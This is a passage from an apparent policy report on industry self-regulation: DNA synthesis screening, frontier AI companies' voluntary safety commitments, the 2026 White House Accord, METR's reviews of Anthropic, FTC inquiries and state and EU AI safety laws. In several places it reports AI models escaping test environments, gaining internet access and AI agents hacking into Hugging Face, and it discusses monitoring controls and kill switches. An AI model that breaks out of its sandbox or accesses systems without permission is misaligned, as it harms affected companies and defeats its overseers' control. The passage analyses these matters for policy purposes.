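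Federal certification gives screening the independent tests and penalties that the consortium never had. A supplier that loses its federal certificate will lose every customer with a federal life sciences grant, whereas one that leaves the consortium loses very little. Mehta and Hopkins cite an estimate that the government funds 75% of American life sciences research, so most suppliers will probably want to qualify. Those that sell only to privately funded laboratories have little reason to. A future president could also change the policy, and NIST can do the work only if it has the money.

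### Which companies want a law

Two bills in Congress would cover private customers as well. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the first in January 2026. It would direct the Commerce Department to make suppliers screen their orders and customers. The Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* adds that the bill provides for audits and test orders. A bipartisan House bill followed in August. Both will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027, and NTI wants the next Congress to pass a combined version early in its term.

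The American biotechnology companies Twist and Ginkgo have endorsed screening bills. Gammack, whose company sells synthetic DNA and screens its orders, gives the fullest account of a supplier's reasons in *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. He says screening is expensive, delays some orders and occasionally means turning down revenue, so a supplier that skips it may win the sale. He calls the consortium useful but "largely an honor system". He also argues that one supplier's failure can undo the others' work, and that separate state laws, such as one proposed in California, would be hard to administer and easy to avoid.

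Responsible companies' complaint that they are being undercut is credible. The White House accepts it in the preamble to its policy, and Mehta and Hopkins report that smaller suppliers were still screening inconsistently in 2024. But none of these accounts includes figures for the orders that responsible companies have lost, and the cost of expert review in 2009 suggests that skipping it may give a supplier only a small price advantage. Customers could care more about avoiding delays and awkward questions than about a 2% discount.

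Large suppliers might also support a law because it would raise their rivals' costs. They can spread the salaries of screening staff over many more orders than small suppliers can, and Mehta and Hopkins warn that regulation could entrench them. Free screening software reduces this advantage, but somebody still has to investigate customers. Companies that offer screening as a service could help small suppliers by sharing that cost among them.

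The industry seems to have used public guidance to lower a screening standard in 2009, and some of its leading companies now want a law that would make other companies follow one. Both positions fit the interests of a company that already screens, which wants rules that are cheap to follow and that bind its competitors. In the two-firm example, that means a law with a low k. In 2009 the large suppliers already screened and were arguing about how much to spend on it, whereas Gammack is complaining about companies that do not screen at all. The leading companies have also changed, since neither Twist nor Ginkgo was among the consortium's five founders. The current leaders' support for a law may weaken if the Commerce Department writes expensive rules.

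AI companies have joined the campaign because their products could help people with little training misuse biology. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter in June 2026 asking Congress to make screening and record-keeping compulsory, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*. Such a law would cost their companies almost nothing and could prevent a disaster that the public might blame on them, so their signatures are poor evidence of how they would respond to equally strict rules on AI.

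### European and British rules

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed compulsory screening for every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU. National governments would audit suppliers and could fine them up to 5% of their worldwide annual revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt the law in 2027. Britain published voluntary guidance in October 2024 that resembles the American guidance of the year before. New Zealand's government has proposed compulsory screening as part of a wider gene technology bill, which has stalled because of a dispute over genetically modified organisms.

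If the EU requires screening before Congress does, American companies that sell in Europe will have to screen their European orders. They would then have more reason to want an American law, because a competitor that sold only to private customers in the United States could still avoid the cost of screening.

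## Voluntary safety commitments by frontier AI companies

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been making voluntary safety promises for three years when their heads asked Congress in June 2026 to regulate DNA suppliers. All three are frontier developers, companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Governments worry that such models could help people build weapons, or could break into computer systems without being told to. Some state and European laws now cover some of these risks, but voluntary promises are still the main instrument at the US federal level, and the companies have mostly judged for themselves whether they kept them.

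### Promises to governments in 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 the Biden administration announced eight commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies, including Nvidia and IBM, signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The signatories promised to test their models for dangerous capabilities, with outside help, and to share what they learned about risks with each other and governments. They also promised to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who steals the weights can run the model. The other commitments were to reward people who report security flaws, label AI-generated sound and images, report publicly on what models can do, and research AI's risks and benefits to society.

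The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* presented these promises as a step toward an executive order and bipartisan legislation. Until then, nobody was assigned to check them. Fortune (2023) noted that some of the commitments called for outside oversight without specifying who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. The text set no penalty, so a company that broke a promise risked little more than bad publicity.

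The scope was also loose, since the July version covered only models more powerful than any then available. A company that trailed the leaders could have released a new model without triggering those duties. The September version covered any model more powerful than the signatory's own best. The commitments were to last until regulations on the same issues came into force, but after Donald Trump won the 2024 election it was unclear whether anyone still expected companies to honour them. For *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*, FedScoop asked all 16 signatories whether they would, and only some explicitly said yes. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment.

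A few days after the first White House announcement, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* noted that three of the seven original signatories were missing. Two of them, Amazon and Meta, joined in May 2024. According to IAPP's *After White House announcement, top tech companies form AI partnership*, the founders wanted the Forum to work on technical evaluations, benchmarks and best practices. Its stated aims did not include inspecting or punishing members. The nuclear operators' institute could threaten a member's insurance, but an AI company that left the Forum would lose some shared information and could keep selling its models.

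In May 2024, 16 companies made a more ambitious set of commitments at a summit in Seoul. They included France's Mistral AI, China's Zhipu AI and Elon Musk's xAI, none of which had signed the White House commitments. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) sets out three outcomes: companies should manage severe risks, be accountable for doing so, and be open about it with outsiders. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework, its own policy on testing for severe risks and responding to them, before a summit in France in February 2025. Each also agreed to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risk below them.

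A promise to stop demands more of a company than a promise to publish a report, but each company set its own thresholds and decided whether a model had crossed them. The summit's hosts had no power to inspect models or fine anyone.

### What the 2023 signatories could show

The best evidence on how companies treat such promises comes from *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each an excerpt from the original text. A company earned a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 363 (75.6%), and the whole team settled the rest.

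| Company | Score | Forum member at the end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83.3% | Yes |
| Anthropic | 80.0% | Yes |
| Google | 76.7% | Yes |
| Microsoft | 73.3% | Yes |
| Amazon, Meta | 66.7% | Yes |
| IBM | 53.3% | No |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50.0% | No |
| Cohere | 43.4% | No |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 36.7% | No |
| Apple | 13.3% | No |

The average was about 53%. (Adobe's score may be a misprint, since the paper's averages fit a figure nearer 50%.) Anthropic and Microsoft, which had declined to tell FedScoop whether they would keep their promises, were in the top four.

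Companies did best on commitments that also helped them sell their products. All 16 reported what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average score was 17% and 11 companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero. Only Anthropic disclosed a programme for detecting employees who might steal or leak the weights. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let a federal institute test their models.

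A low score does not prove that a company broke its commitments. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish evidence, and describing security in detail helps thieves. Some points were also easy to earn. Companies that made no sound or image models got full marks for labelling sound and images. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The percentages therefore measure how much good conduct a company could document, which may be more or less than its actual good conduct.

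Members of the Forum averaged 74% and the other signatories 41%. Membership itself often earned a company the point for discussing risks in a shared forum, but that one point out of 30 could account for only about 3 of the 34 percentage points between the groups. It is still doubtful that the Forum caused the difference. The companies that signed first also scored higher, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises were closer to what those companies were already doing. Researchers had a similar problem with Responsible Care, whose members differed from other firms before they joined.

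### Frameworks that depend on competitors

The companies' own safety frameworks contain more specific promises than any they made to governments. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, followed by OpenAI that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Each describes levels of dangerous capability, such as the ability to substantially help someone make a biological weapon, and the safeguards required at each level. In its original policy, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle.

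As in the two-firm example, such a promise puts a company at a disadvantage if its competitors have not made it. Two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote exceptions for that situation. OpenAI's April 2025 framework lets the company relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has actually changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Anthropic's October 2024 policy contained a similar exception. If Anthropic used it, the company would also make the case for regulation to the US government.

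A conditional promise has an advantage. If B knows that A will drop its safeguards as soon as B does, B has less to gain from going first. With the payoffs in the example, B would earn 3 instead of 2 in the year it defected and then 0 instead of 2 in every later year. B should keep the standard as long as it values each year's profit at least a third as much as the previous year's. But suppose that getting ahead once is worth 20, because the winner attracts customers and investors for years. B would then keep the standard only if it valued next year's profit at least 90% as much as this year's. Many people in AI think the race offers this kind of lasting advantage. Companies also need to be able to tell whether the condition has been met, and outsiders often cannot tell whether two companies' safeguards are comparable. If every developer makes its promise conditional, the least careful one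 can end up releasing all the others from theirs.

In February 2026 Anthropic went further and replaced its commitment to pause unilaterally with published safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models. It argued that if one developer paused while less careful ones continued, those developers would set the pace and the world could become less safe. The argument is reasonable if the other developers would continue, and Anthropic could hardly have stopped them. But any company could use the same argument to excuse itself from a burdensome standard, and the banks that left the climate alliance could have said much the same about lending to oil companies.

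Anthropic changed its policy openly and faced no formal penalty. No association could have stopped the change, because Anthropic had made its promise to the public and kept the right to revise the policy.

### Pauses that nobody required

In 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI held back some of their work. According to Axios, OpenAI announced on August 18 a two-week pause of some of its reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and reward. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a broader pause from September 20 to October 1, when the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after one of them gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI now trains those models without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

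OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model on September 28, according to WBOI's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the next day that pacing its progress "includes sometimes not training a model".

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a longer delay on November 30 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). To improve security and alignment (making models behave as their developers intend), the company put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Amodei said no incident prompted the decision. Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help with research on making models more capable.

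These decisions are evidence against the simplest version of the two-firm example, in which a firm never bears a cost that its competitor avoids. One explanation is that a developer, like a nuclear operator, pays for some of its own accidents. If its model breaks into another company's computers, the developer may be sued and lose customers. OpenAI's September pause followed this kind of trouble.

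The pauses were also small enough for a company to bear alone. OpenAI's lasted 11 days. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research during the delay, and its competitors have not agreed to stop. A company may well take a pause it would never have promised in advance if it can choose when the pause starts and ends, but other people cannot plan around such a pause.

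### The White House Accord

In June 2026 President Trump signed an order inviting developers to voluntarily give the government their most powerful models for testing up to 30 days before release. Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models* reports that an earlier draft had allowed up to 90 days and that the companies had pushed for 14. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that the order expressly ruled out using the scheme to create a mandatory licence.

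In July a large number of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, got into the software platform Hugging Face without permission. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed incidents during 2026 in which models had reached beyond their test environments. On September 29 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed a one-page document called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI.

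The signatories agreed that each developer of frontier models should have four layers of control. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes them:

- controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use, including whether it hacks into systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that checks them too
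- an independent committee of the company's board that receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The companies also said they would meet regularly to establish standards. Three of them are separately planning a standards body.

The accord's main author, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, also signed it. Stan (2026), in *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, summarises reports by Semafor and Politico that Zuckerberg thought of the accord after talking to House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner, and circulated a draft before the White House lunch where the executives agreed to it. Nvidia's Jensen Huang helped to gather support. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the lunch. Their companies had signed the 2023 commitments and belonged to the Forum, but they did not sign the accord, and there is no obvious penalty for staying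 out.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and predicted that the companies would police one another. His reason, quoted in Scribner, Mills and Curi's *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (2026), was that "their companies are at stake" if something goes wrong. That risk gives each company a motive to watch its competitors but no right to inspect them. According to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026), the accord does not settle who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* adds that the accord names no federal agency to supervise compliance and sets no penalties.

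In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of the federal committee that reviews foreign investments criticises the accord's wording. He says his committee had to write agreements it could verify and enforce. He would have struck out the words "believe" and "should", which introduce the four layers, because nobody can show that a company has broken commitments worded this way. The accord ends more firmly. In the version quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the companies say they "are committed to doing this" whether or not a law requires it.

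The administration added dates at a meeting on December 3. Each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for its technical controls by December 31, 2026. It is to have minimum internal standards for those controls by January 31, 2027. It will also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review its compliance, according to the White House statement quoted by CNA (2026). There is no deadline for the auditors to finish, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

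These dates are an improvement, because anyone can ask on January 1 which auditor a company has hired, but they do little about the quality of the audit. Each company can write undemanding standards, hire an auditor to confirm that it meets them and report success to its own board. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that the accord leaves companies free to define the scope of their own oversight. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, is more favourable and sees it as a path towards a standard for self-regulation, though some questions remain open. The auditors' peer reviews, including one that passed Andersen after leaving out its Enron audits, suggest that much will depend on who chooses the reviewer and whether the reviewer may examine the worst cases.

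AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, an article in an opinion newsletter, makes two harsher charges. One is that the accord commits the signatories to less than they had been demanding from the government. It cites Anthropic, whose chief executive had called for a slowdown and for outside evaluators inside the companies, and OpenAI, which had dropped its opposition to safety bills in California. But the president opposed binding rules, so a weak accord was probably the most that either company could get from him, and signing it is poor evidence of what they wanted.

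The other charge is that the accord is a strategy for raising rivals' costs. In it, the signatories accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". If Congress did so, six companies would have written rules that they already followed, while smaller developers would have to build compliance departments from nothing. The claim that the six already followed the rules is plausible, since WBOI also reports that they were already taking some of the steps or had promised to. But the accord covers companies that train frontier models, and few small developers do. How much a law would burden small developers would depend on which companies it covered.

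The accord may also have served to forestall a law, though there was little prospect of a federal one at the time. Trump promised on the day of the signing never to "stifle" the technology, and Johnson described agreement in Congress as "elusive", according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. In the two-firm example, a one-in-four chance of a harsh law was enough to keep the firms honest. In September, the companies probably thought a federal law was less likely than that. The chance may rise once Democrats control Congress in 2027, though Trump could still veto a bill.

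### Outside reviewers and public criticism

Anthropic has let an outside evaluator with no legal powers examine some of its claims. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed the company's argument that, as of July 2026, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims that nobody had given them. In *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on October 20, 2026, METR's best guess was that the conclusion was right. It attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

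METR had also seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version of the report, and these led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is the strongest argument for letting outsiders see confidential material.

In a second assessment, in November, METR used internal data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It judged that the August risk report had understated the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. The reason may be good, but the arrangement let the company under review decide what the public could see. On November 10, Anthropic disclosed in a securities filing that it had met its own policy's threshold for AI-accelerated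 progress. It based this on what it expected of future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

METR looks independent compared with the auditors' peer reviewers. It published a critical verdict on a leading company while that company was preparing to go public. But it cannot demand documents, and a developer that disliked its conclusions could stop inviting it. The accountants' oversight board was in the same position when it asked the largest firms for their records and waited six months without receiving them.

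Public criticism of Anthropic increased sharply on November 18, when the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a statement calling it "not a safe AI company". The signatories objected that Anthropic warned about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's February decision to drop its commitment to pause. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) lists Judea Pearl, Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark among the signatories, who ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

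Anthropic's February explanation is its main answer to the complaint about the pause. It does not fully answer the complaint about racing, because a company that expects others to continue can still choose how hard to push them. Amodei announced the training delay 12 days after the statement appeared. The statement may have contributed to the delay, though a company would probably need longer to plan such a change. It cannot have done much commercial damage, since customers mostly judge a coding assistant by how well it writes code.

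### What the law can do about a broken promise

Federal law already forbids companies to deceive their customers, including about safety commitments they made voluntarily. The FTC can act against claims likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. It could easily act against a developer that advertised an external audit it had never commissioned. The FTC can also act against unfair practices, which cause substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the benefits.

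The FTC began investigating several AI companies in the summer of 2026. CBS News reported in October that the agency had confirmed sending subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month, Axios reported that the FTC had demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models. AI Central reports that the agency also planned to question METR.

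The private reviewers lack the power to demand documents, and that power could matter a great deal here. Duball describes a New York Times report, based on company emails, that OpenAI had ignored its staff's security concerns months before the Hugging Face incident. The FTC can order a company to produce such emails, then compare what managers knew with what they told the public.

The FTC's power to punish is more limited. In a first case of this kind, it usually obtains an order against repeating the conduct, and large fines become possible if the company breaks the order. Facebook, now Meta, accepted a user privacy order in 2012 and agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion to settle charges of violating it. A fine that large would concern any AI developer, but seven years is a long delay in such a fast-changing industry.

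Deception law is also hard to apply when a company changes its mind. Anthropic's commitment to pause was not necessarily false when the company made it, and Anthropic announced its withdrawal, so a customer who had relied on the old policy would find it hard to show that anyone had lied. The Seoul thresholds have a similar weakness, because a company sets its own threshold and can decide in good faith that its model has not crossed it. Strict enforcement could even weaken future promises, because cautious lawyers would prefer "should" and "aim" to "will".

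The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is investigating signatories of the accord. He is also a vice chair of the White House task force that agreed the December deadlines with them and is considering how existing liability laws apply to AI. Holding both roles gives him a way to turn a missed deadline into a legal inquiry. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) also reports his warning that companies may use safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep competitors out.

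People can sue an AI company for harm even if it never made a safety promise. Duball reports that OpenAI faces a class action in California over the Hugging Face incident, under a state law against unauthorised access to computers. The plaintiffs argue that the company is responsible even though its agents acted autonomously. Investors may soon have a different kind of claim against Anthropic. Its planned share sale would give them a financial stake in its safety promises, and securities law lets buyers of the shares sue over misleading statements in the prospectus.

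For now, an outside body can hold a leading developer to a public promise to do something verifiable by a set date, such as hiring an auditor by December 31. METR can report that a safety argument is weak, and the FTC can find out whether a company lied about it. But the companies with the most capable models still decide for themselves whether to openly abandon a safeguard or train a model that their own earlier policies would have forbidden, and neither METR nor the FTC can stop them.

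## State and European laws built on the AI companies' own frameworks

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that turn AI companies' safety frameworks into legal duties. Under the state laws, a large developer must publish a framework and follow it, but still decides what the framework contains. Each AI developer therefore has to meet only its own standard, whereas every toymaker had to meet the same one after Congress made the toy industry's safety standard compulsory.

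### The bill that asked for more

California's first attempt, Senate Bill 1047, went well beyond what the companies were doing. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, it would have required frontier developers to determine whether their products could cause mass deaths or cripple public infrastructure, undergo an annual outside audit, and maintain a "kill switch" for shutting a model down. The bill also placed duties on companies that supply computing power. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that experts believed even staunch European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome at the time.

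OpenAI and other large technology companies fought the bill, arguing that it would hold back the AI economy. Anthropic's Dario Amodei told KQED that his company had "mixed feelings". It liked the central idea but feared that precise tests written into law would soon be out of date. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller ones might be just as dangerous, an objection that applies at least as well to the law he signed a year later.

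### How a framework becomes a duty

The later law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These companies must explain how they test for catastrophic risks, when they consider a model dangerous, how they protect model weights and how they respond to incidents. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

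SB 53 does not specify what standards or methods a framework must contain, but a company must follow the framework it writes (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model and send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. It may not make materially false statements about its compliance, although reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt.

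New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois' SB 315 use the same template. The EU's AI Act instead gives developers of the most powerful models four broadly worded duties: to evaluate their models, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. A separate code of practice for general-purpose AI describes how to meet these duties. Signing the code is voluntary, but the Act applies to developers either way.

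| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is covered** | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; main duties only above $500 million in revenue | Large developers, as in California | Large developers, as in California | Developers of models above 10²⁵ operations, or of smaller ones that the EU designates |
| **Who writes the standard** | The company | The company | The company | The company, following the code if it has signed |
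| **Incident deadline** | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 15 days or 72 hours (accounts differ) | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| **Outside audits** | Optional | Optional | Every year, from 2028 | Code requires outside evaluation of models, with exceptions |
| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
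| **In force** | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

CSIS gives the Illinois deadline for reporting incidents as 15 days, while da Costa's *America's Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois* gives it as 72 hours.

For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, the highest state fine for a repeated violation would be $3 million, while the EU could fine it $600 million.

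An Illinois auditor will check whether a company has complied with its own framework, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), whereas under the EU code, outside experts evaluate the model itself. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if it cannot find suitable evaluators or if the model is similar to one already considered safe.

Few companies are large enough for the state laws to apply. Using public estimates from May 2026, CSIS counted only three models above California's computing threshold, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. That count is probably too low because outsiders often have to guess how much computing power a developer used. The Paypers reports that New York expects Anthropic to register too. The state has created an office to oversee the developers, and a new university centre will help it review their frameworks.

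### Which developers supported the laws

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on September 8, 2025, while several trade associations were still fighting it. By then, legislators had made large concessions, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) lists in its analysis of the bill. The legislators had dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and limited some categories of reportable incident to events that caused actual harm.

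Anthropic was the only developer the committee named as a supporter. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, and the technology association TechNet was among three groups that would oppose it unless legislators amended it further. The committee named no developer as an opponent, but that is weak evidence of what Google or Meta wanted, since a company can oppose a bill through its trade association.

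OpenAI tried to make the law easier to satisfy. In an August 2025 letter to Newsom, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), its chief global affairs officer proposed that California treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had announced a week earlier that it would sign the code, and it already worked with the federal centre that tests AI models. Under its own proposal, it would have complied with California's law without doing anything more.

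Lehane argued that a state could not match federal tests that use sensitive information and national security expertise. This is a good argument against a state testing laboratory, but SB 53 mostly required companies to publish what they were doing. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, OpenAI did not support the law until Newsom had signed it.

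The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was stronger than the one that became law. Early versions required outside audits, protected whistleblowers and barred developers from releasing high-risk models, but all three provisions were removed. The NYU Stern Center says the audit requirement was dropped after months of negotiations with heavy industry influence, but it is hard to tell which developers asked for which cuts. OpenAI later backed the weaker version.

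Illinois kept the audit requirement in its bill, SB 315. Capitol News Illinois reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill as it moved through the legislature. TechNet objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards to guide them. Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill in July 2026, making Illinois the first state to require such audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

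Meta refused to sign the EU code in July 2025. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. CSIS reports that others in the industry also thought the code exceeded the Act in its provision on outside evaluation, which the Act does not require. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who led the work on that part of the code, replied that companies should not "grade their own homework". By refusing to sign, Meta remained free to comply with the Act in another way. Its chief executive later signed the White House accord, which also calls for outside auditors but sets no penalties.

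### Binding competitors or accepting an easy law

Anthropic's explanation of its support for SB 53 closely matches the two-firm example, in which a firm that keeps a safety standard loses business to one that doesn't. Anthropic (2025) argued that without the bill, developers could face growing pressure to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. It said the bill would formalise what it and many of its competitors already did, and create "a level playing field where disclosure is mandatory, not optional". The extra cost of a law, k, should be low for a company that already publishes its framework and risk assessments.

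Start-ups would not pay that cost, because the main duties apply only to companies with large revenues. If Anthropic hoped to raise its rivals' costs, those rivals would have been other large developers. Amodei told KQED that Anthropic did not want to stifle competition "or even just be accused of stifling competition".

The less flattering reading is that developers accept a law once it requires no more than they already do. CSIS's comparison of the bills supports this, since the strictest failed and those that became law mirrored industry practice. None of the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan includes a kill switch. CSIS also suggests that the final version of SB 53 had a "lock-in effect", because the New York and Massachusetts bills quickly became more like it. Whoever won the concessions in California may therefore have won them in other states too.

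The state laws demand less than the companies had promised. At the Seoul summit in 2024, developers agreed not to release a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds, a promise that could have stopped a profitable product. New York legislators considered a similar duty but removed it. Governments did turn the companies' promise to publish a framework into law.

Both readings predict that a developer will support a law that requires little change, so support for SB 53 does little to distinguish them. Support for the Illinois bill seems a better test because its audit requirement goes further than the California and New York laws, but OpenAI and Anthropic could still support it without taking on a large burden. An auditor who applies a company's own framework is unlikely to make the company change much, and the first audits are not due until 2028.

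On balance, the second reading explains OpenAI's behaviour better. OpenAI fought SB 1047, the more demanding bill, then tried to get automatic compliance with SB 53 and praised that bill once it was law. In July 2026 Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, welcomed the three state laws as steps towards a common baseline. Anthropic's record fits the first reading better, because it backed SB 53 before the outcome was certain. It also wanted developers to disclose more detail about their tests, and regulators to be able to update the rules. Even so, it had not been willing to give SB 1047 the same support.

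In August 2026, OpenAI went further and asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for conduct that could breach another company's security and expose its confidential information. The Next Web reports that OpenAI was the first major developer to request changes to the law. An expert told Fortune (2026) that the request might help OpenAI keep its lead by hindering competitors.

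That may be part of the explanation, but the timing suggests another reason. A month earlier, OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face during a test. The company was already tightening its own controls and needed to repair its reputation, so the proposed duty would have been easier for OpenAI to meet than for a competitor that had not started tightening its controls.

### What a company can still change

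Under SB 53, a company can rewrite its framework whenever it likes. After a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification, but no official has to approve either. In February 2026, a month after the law took effect, Anthropic replaced its promise to pause training, a change that nothing in the law prevents.

The law in the two-firm example forces both firms to keep the standard, whereas SB 53 only forces a firm to announce that it is lowering its own. The announcement still has some value, especially where developers have made their promises conditional on what others do. A company can check whether a competitor has dropped a safeguard by reading the competitor's new framework instead of relying on rumours.

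But requiring a company to follow its framework achieves little if the framework is weak. CSIS cites ratings by the non-profit SaferAI, which judged every company's risk management weak or very weak, with a top score of 34%. Like strict enforcement of deception law, SB 53 may push companies towards vaguer promises.

There is a reasonable case for starting with companies' own frameworks. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to act before governments know which safety practices work, because waiting could be dangerous. The law lets companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own practices and disclose the evidence, so that legislators can write better rules later. The EU also leaves developers a lot of discretion, and Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) worry in *Regulating AI Agents* that this could dilute the limits on AI systems that act by themselves.

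The approach depends on someone checking what the companies disclose. California took a step towards that in September 2026, when Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that auditors will have to register with the state and avoid conflicts of interest, but that no developer has to hire one. Nine days later, Newsom ordered faster implementation and asked experts how to strengthen the state's AI safety laws. His order raises the possibility of placing verifiers inside frontier companies. It also brings back the idea of a kill switch, two years after he vetoed a bill that would have required one.

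### The first alleged breach

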